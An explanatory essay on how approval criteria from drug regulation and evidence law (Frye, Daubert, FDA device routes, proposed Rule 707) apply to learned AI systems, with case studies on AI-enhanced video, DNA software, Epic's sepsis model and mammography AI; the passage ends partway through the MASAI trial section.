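# Approval standards for deploying AI systems in high-stakes settings

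## What does approval mean, and where do the three criteria come from?

An approval standard sets out the evidence required before anyone may use a product or method. Regulators apply such standards to medicines and aircraft, and judges apply them to scientific testimony, because a mistake can deprive someone of life or liberty. The wording differs between fields, but three criteria recur. General acceptance means that the relevant experts agree a method is sound for its purpose. Established safety and effectiveness means that evidence of a required kind shows the benefits are real and outweigh the harms in the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and population named in the application. Use under accepted standards means that people will use the product or method within recognised technical, professional and supervisory rules.

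Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and company heads have argued over whether artificial intelligence should need similar approval. Their usual model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes positions on both sides. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable systems, while the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called such a regime a recipe for technological stagnation. The comparison with medicines is difficult because AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can state or test all of it beforehand.

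### Testing joined to a power to refuse

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation by two linked powers. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The regulator needs both powers, because it has little influence over how firms run tests if it cannot refuse approval, and refusing without tests only creates a barrier to entry. Together, these powers also lead a firm to test more than it otherwise would, long before any decision, because the regulator's bar is probably higher than the firm's own. Most of the cost of the regime comes from those tests. In a looser sense that applies outside pharmaceuticals, approval is permission to deploy, given by someone with the power to refuse it and based on evidence produced beforehand.

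Several arrangements resemble approval but lack one of its parts. Under self-certification, the maker checks its own product against a standard and declares that it complies. US carmakers do this for federal safety standards, and no agency approves a new model before it goes on sale. A disclosure duty requires a developer to hand over information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers of certain large models to report test results to the government, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that such a duty need not lead to any decision on release. Voluntary review depends on the developer's consent, so a developer may decline it or disregard its result. At a summit in the United Kingdom, large AI companies promised in principle to have some models tested before release.

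Liability requires no permission in advance and applies only after someone is harmed. *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (McNair and Price, 2022) describes how US state law lets an injured person recover damages when a developer, hospital or clinician falls below the standard of care. The injured person must prove what caused the harm, which the AI Now Institute considers a serious obstacle in cases involving AI. Approval does not replace liability, and drug companies can still be sued over medicines the FDA has approved. The institute argues that regulators should act early because their leverage peaks before market entry and drops sharply afterwards. This argument draws on drug regulation, where a firm cannot sell without approval, and it applies only to markets with a similar requirement.

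### The legal origins

The general acceptance criterion comes from a murder trial. James Frye's lawyers wanted the jury to hear from William Marston, a psychologist who had measured Frye's blood pressure under questioning and claimed to detect deception from it. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld him in *Frye v. United States* (1923; reprinted in full in Lepore, 2015). The judges conceded that they could not say exactly when a discovery passes from the experimental stage to the demonstrable one, so they required a method to have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Marston's method had not gained it among physiologists and psychologists. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, this remained the dominant rule in American courts until 1993.

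The rule leaves open how to measure acceptance, and an early survey shows why that is a problem. In 1927 the legal scholar C. T. McCormick reported on a questionnaire sent to 88 members of the American Psychological Association, asking whether deception tests were accurate enough for judges and jurors to consider. According to Lepore, eighteen answered yes, thirteen answered no, and seven were doubtful. The *Frye* opinion gives no threshold for deciding whether eighteen out of thirty-eight is general acceptance, and no way to decide whether psychologists were the right people to poll. Even Marston, the method's inventor, made his answer depend on who would be using it. He said no if judges and jurors were to interpret the records themselves, and yes if the records served as a basis for expert testimony.

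American drug law uses expert agreement differently, as grounds for an exemption from approval. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as "new", and so needs approval, unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe and effective for the uses on its label. The Supreme Court narrowed this exemption in 1973, when it held that the experts' recognition of effectiveness must rest on the kind of controlled studies that approval would require.

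Congress passed that law in 1938, after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people. It required makers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and they could go ahead if the agency didn't object in time. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the agency now had to explicitly approve a drug before it could be sold. The typical investigation is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, so that a difference in outcomes is evidence of the drug's effect.

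Congress extended the scheme to medical devices in 1976, with a less strict standard. As McNair and Price explain, the law sorts devices into three classes by the risk to patients if the device fails, and the riskiest need approval before sale, which requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The FDA accepts more varied evidence for devices than for drugs, partly because engineers can usually predict how a device will fail. In both fields, the FDA finds a product safe and effective only under stated conditions of use, not in general.

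The criterion of use under accepted standards has no founding case of its own. One source is a 1951 amendment to the drug law, which required prescriptions for drugs that are unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision. Another is the standard of care in liability law, under which courts compare what a professional did with what competent colleagues would have done. Both rest on the idea that a product's safety depends partly on the people around it. For example, a drug too toxic for a patient to take alone may be acceptable if a physician sets the dose and watches for problems.

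### Two places where the criteria meet

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs of abuse into five schedules, with Schedule I the most restrictive. Under the U.S. Code, a drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, "no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States", and "a lack of accepted safety for use" under medical supervision. Congress did not define any of these phrases, so the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the Act, had to decide what they meant.

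*How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) describes how the DEA at first equated accepted medical use with FDA approval for marketing. A federal court rejected this in 1987 because a drug can lack approval for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as a defective label or the lack of a patent, which leaves no company willing to pay for an application. The agency then drew up eight requirements. In 1991 another court objected to three of them, including general availability and use by a substantial segment of the profession. One purpose of Schedule I is to keep doctors from obtaining a drug too easily, so a drug on that schedule could never have met those three. Any approval regime has the same problem if it counts experience in practice as evidence of acceptance while forbidding the practice.

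The DEA's revised test of 1992, for drugs without FDA approval, has five requirements, and a drug must meet all of them:

1. The drug's chemistry is known and reproducible.
2. Adequate studies of its safety exist.
3. Adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works.
4. Qualified experts accept it.
5. The scientific evidence is widely available.

The fourth requirement is a smaller version of the *Frye* standard, and the second and third come from drug law. A court upheld the test in 1994, but only as a reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It deferred to the agency under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

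In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed another test. It asked first for widespread medical use under licensed practitioners in state-authorised programmes, and then for credible scientific support, which need not reach the level of the trials behind FDA approval. Marijuana met both requirements. More than 30,000 practitioners were authorised to recommend it, for over six million patients. The Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana*, a legal opinion of April 2024, called the DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow" and the HHS test sufficient. According to Kreit, the department's lawyers criticised the DEA for never looking at whether practitioners were using the drug, while the DEA objected that states legislate with less rigour than federal agencies must show.

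So the two agencies disagreed about what counts as acceptance. The DEA held that experts accept a drug when controlled studies have persuaded them, while HHS also considered the conduct of practitioners and those who license them. Kreit sides with the broader reading and points to the drafting history. An early version of the bill required a "well documented and approved" medical use for Schedule III, and Congress changed this to "currently accepted". The change suggests a lower bar, though Kreit admits that no record explains it. HHS's own findings give some reason for caution about treating practice as evidence. The department found widespread medical experience with marijuana for at least fifteen conditions, but when the FDA examined the seven it expected to have the best evidence, it found credible support for only three.

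The dispute remains open. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved marijuana products, and those under state medical licences, to Schedule III. But Mondaq's *DOJ's April 2026 Cannabis Order* (2026) notes that the order relied on a treaty power that requires none of the usual findings, so it did not settle what "accepted" means. A hearing on the remaining marijuana followed. Angell's *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing* (2026) reported in November that the judge had not yet decided.

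Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, applies the criteria together when deciding what to pay for. The Social Security Act bars payment for care that is not "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury, but does not define the phrase. Under the programme's manual for claims contractors, a service should be safe and effective, not experimental, and appropriate for the patient, which includes delivery in line with accepted standards of medical practice, in a suitable setting and by qualified staff. Earlier editions also told contractors to look for general acceptance by the medical community. The agency that runs Medicare wrote a definition into a regulation in January 2021 and repealed it that November, before it took effect. A refusal to pay does not forbid anyone to use a product, but the AI Now Institute counts insurers and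 physicians as a second line of defence where the FDA's own review has been too lax.

### What a learned system is

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. For a system that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, the designers fix only the general form of the calculation. The program takes the image as a grid of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs an estimated probability of disease between 0 and 1. The parameters are the multipliers, often millions of them, and they start at random values. During training, the program processes images whose diagnosis is already known, measures how far its output was from the right answer, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of rounds, the errors are small. Training therefore searches for parameters θ that make the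 average of L(f(x, θ), y) low across the training examples, where x is an image, y its true diagnosis, f the calculation and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Nobody picks the individual values, and a doctor who inspected them would find no diagnostic rule to evaluate.

A system with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low error on them is weak evidence that it will work on new patients. Developers therefore keep part of the data out of training and measure the error on it at the end. This test error is a reliable estimate of the error on future patients only if the developers have not kept adjusting the system to improve its test score and future patients resemble those in the test data.

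Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and the data it receives in use. Suppose a diagnostic program is right about 95% of adults and 70% of children. On a test set with nine adults for every child, it scores 92.5%. In a hospital where half the patients are children, it scores 82.5%, although its parameters are the same. A new scanner can also cause distribution shift, as can a new disease that changes what a given shadow on the lung means.

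McNair and Price note that engineers design most devices from an understanding of how they work and confirm the design largely through bench tests. They say this is generally not true of clinical AI, where the learning process is itself a kind of observational study. The evidence that a learned system works is therefore more closely tied to its underlying data than the evidence for a pacemaker is.

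### What the criteria take for granted

All three criteria depend on the product being stable, and the DEA's first requirement makes this explicit. Marijuana fails that requirement, however good its trials, because the plant's chemistry varies from strain to strain. Kreit recounts that in 1986, after the FDA approved dronabinol, a synthetic version of the plant's main psychoactive compound, the DEA moved it to a lower schedule, but only in one formulation, dissolved in sesame oil inside a gelatin capsule. Experts can agree about a capsule with a fixed formulation, and a trial of one batch is evidence about the next. A learned system is similarly stable if its parameters are frozen, but it becomes more like the plant if its developer keeps retraining it.

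They also depend on a known use. The DEA looks for an effect on "a specific, recognized disorder", Medicare's contractors look at the patient's condition, and a professional standard can exist only for a task that a profession recognises.

They also depend on someone being able to list and count the possible harms. To take Carpenter and Ezell's example, drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have the statistics to estimate its frequency. A trial can then compare the number of injuries with the number of recoveries. The AI Now Institute thinks a comparable exercise is feasible for an AI product with one defined application, but doubts that anyone could identify in advance the possible harms of the underlying models on which developers build such products.

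## Can agreement among experts show that a learned system is fit for use?

There is a good case for relying on general acceptance. Knowledge about a method is scattered among the people who have used it, tested it and seen it fail, and no judge or official could gather all of it in a hearing. Agreement among those people summarises their experience. It is also easy to establish, because the publications, professional guidance and willing witnesses usually exist already, without a new trial. Relying on it also spares the decision-maker from ruling on science. In *United States v. Addison* (1974), the court that had decided *Frye* defended its rule on this last ground, reasoning that the people best qualified to judge a method should have the decisive voice.

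A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how strong agreement can be as evidence. If eleven experts each have a 70% chance of judging a method correctly, and each judges independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. Adding more experts of the same quality brings that probability closer to 100%. But if all eleven rely on the same study, they are right or wrong together, and the majority does no better than a single expert. If each is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse than a smaller one. Agreement is therefore strong evidence only when the experts are competent on the exact question and have reached their views independently.

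Courts have already applied the criterion of expert agreement to AI. Admitting evidence resembles approving a system, because a judge examines the method beforehand and can keep its results from the jury. The decision is narrower than most approvals because it covers one use in one case.

### The enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

Joshua Puloka was accused of killing three people in a shooting outside a bar near Seattle in 2021. He claimed self-defence, and a bystander had filmed part of the incident on a phone. The video was blurry and low-resolution, so the defence wanted to show the jury copies sharpened with a commercial AI program from Topaz Labs. Washington's courts still follow the *Frye* standard, which requires the relevant experts to accept both the theory behind a method and the technique that applies it.

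The enhanced copies had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original recording, and the program had supplied the extra ones. Older methods of enlarging an image also add pixels, but they calculate each one from its neighbours by a fixed formula, such as an average, so another analyst can repeat the calculation. A learned program adds whatever pixels its training makes likely. The result can look like a better recording of the event even though part of it is a guess about what such events usually look like.

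The defence witness who had made the copies worked in creative video production and had no forensic training. He did not know which videos the developer had used to train the program, or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary. The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a forensic video analyst who had compared the copies with the original. He testified that the program had removed some information and added detail that the phone had not recorded, which changed the meaning of parts of the video. He also said that forensic analysts did not accept the process.

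In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced copies of the video because forensic video analysts, whom he treated as the relevant community, had not accepted AI enhancement. His choice of community decided the outcome. Film-makers use such programs routinely, and a poll of them might well have shown acceptance. But film-makers want a convincing picture, while a jury deciding who acted first needs to know what the camera recorded. McCullough also feared a "trial within a trial" over a process that outside experts could not review.

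The order comes from a trial court and binds no other judge, but it shows the criterion working as its defenders intend. McCullough had to decide only whether the relevant experts trusted the program for this purpose, not how it had produced any given pixel. The drawback of this narrower question is that the ruling gives no measure of how often the program misleads. A far more accurate program would also have failed if forensic analysts had not yet examined it.

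### Acceptance as one factor among several

Federal courts no longer treat acceptance as decisive. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and the lower courts had rejected their experts' methods as not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony, had displaced *Frye*. The judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable, and the Court suggested several things to consider:

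- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

No item on the list is decisive. Rule 702 now requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule's drafters amended it in 2023 to state this standard of proof because many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh when the judge should have decided them first.

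The video in *Puloka* would probably have fared no better under *Daubert*, since the defence had no error rate or published validation to offer. A new system with strong test results but few users could pass *Daubert* and fail *Frye*, while a popular but untested system could do the reverse. *Daubert* has an advantage for learned systems because it directs attention to measured error, and experts cannot check these systems' inner workings by inspection. But it also requires judges to assess the science themselves, which *Frye* left to experts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, doubted that the federal evidence rule obliged or authorised judges to become "amateur scientists".

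### The attempt to write a rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it leaves a gap when nobody testifies as an expert. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, gives the example of a facial recognition match that reaches the jury through a witness who ran the program but cannot explain it. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin looks to hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements, for a remedy. The committee doubted that hearsay law would apply, because it relies on cross-examination to test statements and nobody can cross-examine a program.

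The committee proposed its own solution, a new Rule 707. Under the text it published in August 2025, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The rule would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments." The law firm Proskauer cites the committee's example of a malpractice case in which a party offers an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician missed a diagnosis. The text does not mention general acceptance, but a judge could still consider it under *Daubert*, only as evidence that the method is reliable.

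Of the 59 written comments on the draft rule received by the February 2026 deadline, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often works like expert testimony. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that the term "machine-generated" could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. Others warned that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule's text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and several commenters feared that the rule would let parties present AI conclusions without calling an expert.

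Another objection, made in a submission in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), was that the borrowed standard would require judges to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The submission proposed admissibility standards written for machines. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, replied that separate standards would also cause problems, because parties often present AI output through an expert. A court would then have to apply one standard to the output and another to the expert's testimony about it.

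The Justice Department and the federal public defenders disagreed about whether litigants were already presenting AI evidence without experts. The department said they were not, and that judges could already demand an expert where they needed one. Nicole Owens, a federal defender from Idaho, answered that her colleagues were seeing such evidence in their cases. Investigators use a tool called Cellebrite to copy the contents of phones, and she said a plain copy may need no expert. But if someone feeds the copied data into an AI tool that infers who was working with whom, she said, the result is an opinion, and a court should examine it as one.

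In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge. Another required an expert at trial as well, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine. Members preferred the third, under which a party must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court may rely on other proof. This version also replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required notice to the other side.

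The accompanying note says that some AI systems may reach results in ways nobody can explain. It advises courts to find, in most such cases, that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this problem if an expert shows how the developer trained the system and validation studies establish a low error rate. The presumption in favour of explanation is therefore weaker than it first appears. For a learned system, the expert would mostly be explaining the training and the test results. The note also tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether the validation conditions resembled the case, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

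The redraft also leaves room for something close to general acceptance. It exempts facts that a court may "judicially notice", meaning facts so far beyond reasonable dispute that nobody has to prove them. The reporter's example was distances from Google Maps. The Justice Department called this exemption too subjective. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, predicted that courts would gradually agree on which technologies should qualify. If she is right, judges will build a list of accepted products case by case, with no standard for deciding when a product belongs on it.

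Instead of publishing the redraft for comment, the committee first put it before outside specialists. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The redraft's definition does little to help, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, whether or not the system learned from data. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). For now, federal judges can apply *Daubert* to experts who use AI, but they have no specific rule for AI output presented without an expert.

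### DNA software and its source code

Courts have more experience with programs that interpret DNA mixtures. A sample from a crime scene may hold small amounts of DNA from several people, and an analyst often cannot separate their profiles by eye. The program considers many possible combinations of profiles and calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) ÷ P(data | an unknown person contributed instead)

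A ratio of one million means that the laboratory's data are a million times more probable if the suspect is a contributor than if the suspect is not. Nobody can check that number against the truth in a live case, so laboratories validate a program on mixtures they have prepared from known donors. They see whether it gives high ratios to contributors and low ratios to non-contributors.

In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court reviewed a murder conviction that rested partly on TrueAllele, a program from Cybergenetics. New York follows *Frye*, and the judges upheld the finding of general acceptance even though most crime laboratories did not yet use this kind of program at the time of the trial court's hearing. They relied on validation studies, peer-reviewed publications and the program's use in other jurisdictions. The defence objected that the developer had taken part in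 many of the studies and that the company had kept the program's source code secret. The majority thought the studies could show reliability without the code. Judge Jenny Rivera, who agreed only with the result, gave much more weight to the lack of independent validation.

A year earlier, a New Jersey appeals court had taken a different view of the code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), also a murder case involving TrueAllele, it ordered the company to let the defence's experts examine the source code and development records under a protective order before the trial judge decided on general acceptance. The court reasoned that a program can carry out a statistical method wrongly even if scientists accept the method. This had happened with a similar program built by New York City's medical examiner. A defence expert who read its code found a function that discarded some of the data, which the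 published descriptions had not mentioned.

The two rulings are partly compatible, because *Wakefield* concerned what a court may accept as proof, while *Pickett* concerned what the defence may examine to challenge that proof. On proof, Condorcet's condition supports Rivera, because ten experts who have all read the developer's studies are not ten independent sources of evidence. On access, *Pickett* is more persuasive for ordinary software, because validation studies can miss an error that appears only in unusual samples.

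The *Pickett* remedy would achieve less with a learned system. Programmers wrote TrueAllele's method into about 170,000 lines of code, where a patient reader can find a mistake. A learned system's behaviour comes from its parameters, so an opponent would need the trained system itself to run new cases through it, as well as information about the training data. Under the note to the redrafted Rule 707, one consideration is whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through research licences. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed Ontario rules that would require a party to reveal the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. This disclosure would help an opponent decide what to test, but the opponent would still need access to the system to run the tests.

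### Whose agreement, and about what

*Puloka* shows that the choice of expert community can decide the outcome. One response is to choose the experts according to the system's intended use, as the court did there. For a program that reads chest X-rays, that means radiologists, who know what a missed pneumonia does to a patient. But radiologists may be unable to tell whether the developer's test data support its claims, just as a geneticist may be unable to tell whether a program's code carries out the statistics correctly. A court or regulator could require acceptance from both the profession that will use the system and specialists in testing such systems. This would make agreement harder to obtain, and it would not help with uses that belong to no profession, such as asking a chatbot who committed a crime.

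It also matters what the experts agree about. Acceptance of DNA mixture statistics did not guarantee that one city's program applied them properly, and acceptance of a general method is even weaker evidence for a learned system. Two developers can use the same design and training procedure on different data and produce systems with very different errors. Expert acceptance of neural networks for image analysis is therefore almost no evidence about a given product. Experts could instead accept a validation procedure that each version must pass, much as a laboratory accepts a procedure for calibrating its instruments. This is a sound solution, but it changes the role of expert acceptance, because the experts vouch for the procedure and the measured results show whether the product works.

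The same reply also helps with the problem of timing. The killing in *Wakefield* took place in 2010, and the state's highest court did not rule on the software until 2022. Federal rulemaking is also slow. The evidence committee began studying AI in 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the new rule was more than three years away at the earliest. Many AI products go through several versions in that time, so a community that waits to form a view of each version will usually be judging one that its developer has withdrawn. A validation procedure can remain in use after the versions tested with it are gone. Courts have an advantage over hospitals because a piece of evidence comes from one version on one occasion. If the party keeps a copy of that version, experts can still test it years later.

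Wide use is easily mistaken for validity. The court in *Wakefield* counted use in other jurisdictions in the program's favour, but each court that admits a program adds a precedent for the next court to cite without adding evidence that the program is accurate. Forensic science has gone wrong in this way before. American courts admitted microscopic hair comparison for decades, and in 2015 the FBI acknowledged that its examiners had made erroneous statements in at least 90% of the trial transcripts it had reviewed by then.

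Defenders of acceptance can answer that a method in wide use has had more chances to fail in public. This supports the method only to the extent that users find out about its failures. Drivers soon notice when a map gives the wrong distance, so the popularity of digital maps is evidence of their accuracy. But a wrong likelihood ratio may help convict an innocent person without anyone discovering the mistake, and a jury cannot tell which details in a sharpened video the program invented. Experts who agree about such systems need to have seen them tested on cases with known answers, because years of use will not have revealed the errors.

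## What must be shown to establish that a learned system is safe and effective?

Regulators have required learned systems to be safe and effective most often in medicine, where the FDA treats most software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. US law requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, a phrase defined in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). A device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks when people use it as labelled, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will give "clinically significant results" to a significant portion of the people it is meant for. A program that misses some cases of pneumonia can therefore qualify, but high accuracy is not enough, because a program that finds only the cases a radiologist would have found anyway may not benefit patients.

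A manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". This includes well-controlled trials, studies with weaker controls or none, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinions. The amount of evidence required varies with the device, its conditions of use, its warnings and how much experience people have with it. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may accept weaker evidence than a controlled investigation if qualified experts could fairly conclude from it that the device does what its label claims. The experts must be judging data, so a consensus of radiologists with no study behind it would count as unsubstantiated opinion.

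### Three routes to the market

Most devices reach the market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), named after a section of the 1938 Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an equivalent device goes into the predicate's risk class and must meet the same requirements, while a device that is not equivalent goes into Class III, the riskiest. The agency calls a favourable 510(k) decision a clearance and reserves "approval" for Class III devices, but in both cases the maker needs permission before selling.

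The De Novo route is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device that have no suitable predicate. The maker must show that the rules for all devices, together with any special controls for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Special controls can include performance tests or warnings. A successful device can serve as a predicate for later ones. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR through this route. The program checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. The developer had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not.

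Class III devices go through premarket approval. The maker must establish reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, without relying on a predicate, and this usually requires clinical studies. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court cited estimates that FDA staff spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval review and 20 hours on a 510(k). Those figures are thirty years old, but they show how much the extent of review can depend on whether a maker finds a predicate.

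### From stored cases to patient outcomes

All three routes allow very different kinds of study. The quickest kind measures accuracy on stored cases. Researchers run the program on scans with known diagnoses and calculate its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. A developer can test thousands of cases this way in an afternoon. But the scans may be clearer than a clinic's, or come from ill patients more often, and no clinician has to act on the output.

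In a reader study, clinicians read the same cases with and without the program, usually weeks apart so that they don't remember the images, and researchers compare the two sets of diagnoses. This can reveal that clinicians ignore correct alerts or follow wrong ones. It doesn't reproduce the pressures of a working hospital, because the readers know they are in an experiment and no patient's care depends on their diagnoses.

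External validation means testing the program at hospitals that supplied none of its development data. It is the most direct check for distribution shift. But a program can remain accurate at a new hospital and still not improve patients' health if treatment doesn't change or the alert comes too late to help.

A randomised trial compares outcomes for patients treated with and without the program. The result reflects every step between the program's output and the patient's health, including how clinicians used that output. Such trials take years and may need tens of thousands of participants if the outcome is rare.

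Older mammography software shows why the later kinds of study matter. In 1998 the FDA gave premarket approval, its most demanding route, to a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, after studies showed that it could mark cancers radiologists had overlooked. Medicare began paying extra for its use, and most American screening centres adopted such software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) then compared readings for about 324,000 women. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of readings may have differed in other ways, but it showed no sign of the expected benefit. Evidence about what the software could mark was a poor guide to what radiologists would find when they used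 it.

### Why accuracy alone does not predict false alarms

A hospital needs to know how many of a program's alerts will be wrong. It can't calculate this from sensitivity and specificity alone, even if both are measured perfectly, because the number also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two clinics each use it on 10,000 patients.

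In a specialist clinic with 10,000 patients, 20% have the disease. The program flags 1,800 of the 2,000 ill patients and wrongly flags 800 of the 8,000 healthy ones, so 31% of its 2,600 alerts are false.

In a general screening programme, 1% of 10,000 people have the disease. The system flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so 92% of its 1,080 alerts are now false, although the system has not changed.

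If p is the share of patients with the disease, the general formula is:

false share of alerts = (1 − specificity)(1 − p) ÷ [(1 − specificity)(1 − p) + sensitivity × p]

When the prevalence p is small, most alerts come from healthy patients, even if the program is rarely wrong about any one of them. Each false alert can lead to a biopsy, a course of antibiotics or a nurse being called away from another patient. The benefits may therefore outweigh the harms in a specialist clinic but not in general screening. This is one reason the FDA authorises a device for a stated population. The difference between the two settings can be larger than the change in p alone suggests, because sensitivity often falls too when a program moves from advanced disease to early disease.

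### Epic's sepsis model

A sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted shows the risk of skipping external validation. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculated a risk score from each patient's record and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Hospitals had little published evidence about the model beyond what Epic provided.

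*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Epic, the developer, had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have it. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with timely antibiotics.

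Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it and that the researchers had not. This is partly right, because a different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alerts. But it would not have changed how well the scores separate ill patients from healthy ones. And if the model works only after local tuning, a hospital can learn little from the company's own accuracy figures about how the model will perform there.

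The timing of the predictions was also a problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model did about as well as chance on predictions made before clinicians began to suspect sepsis. Its apparent performance seems to have come partly from signs of that suspicion in the record, such as orders for tests or drugs. A study of stored records can easily miss this because the records reflect both the illness and the clinicians' response to it.

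The FDA had not reviewed Epic's sepsis model before hospitals began using it. A 2016 law excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, provided that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and suppliers had treated many prediction tools as exempt. In September 2022 guidance, the FDA took the position that software that raises an alarm about a condition such as sepsis is a device. Epic overhauled its model the same year and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. In 2024, the FDA granted a De Novo request for Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to go through the agency's review.

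### The MASAI mammography trial

Breast cancer screening has produced much stronger evidence. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Sweden. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes the other group, in which a commercial AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

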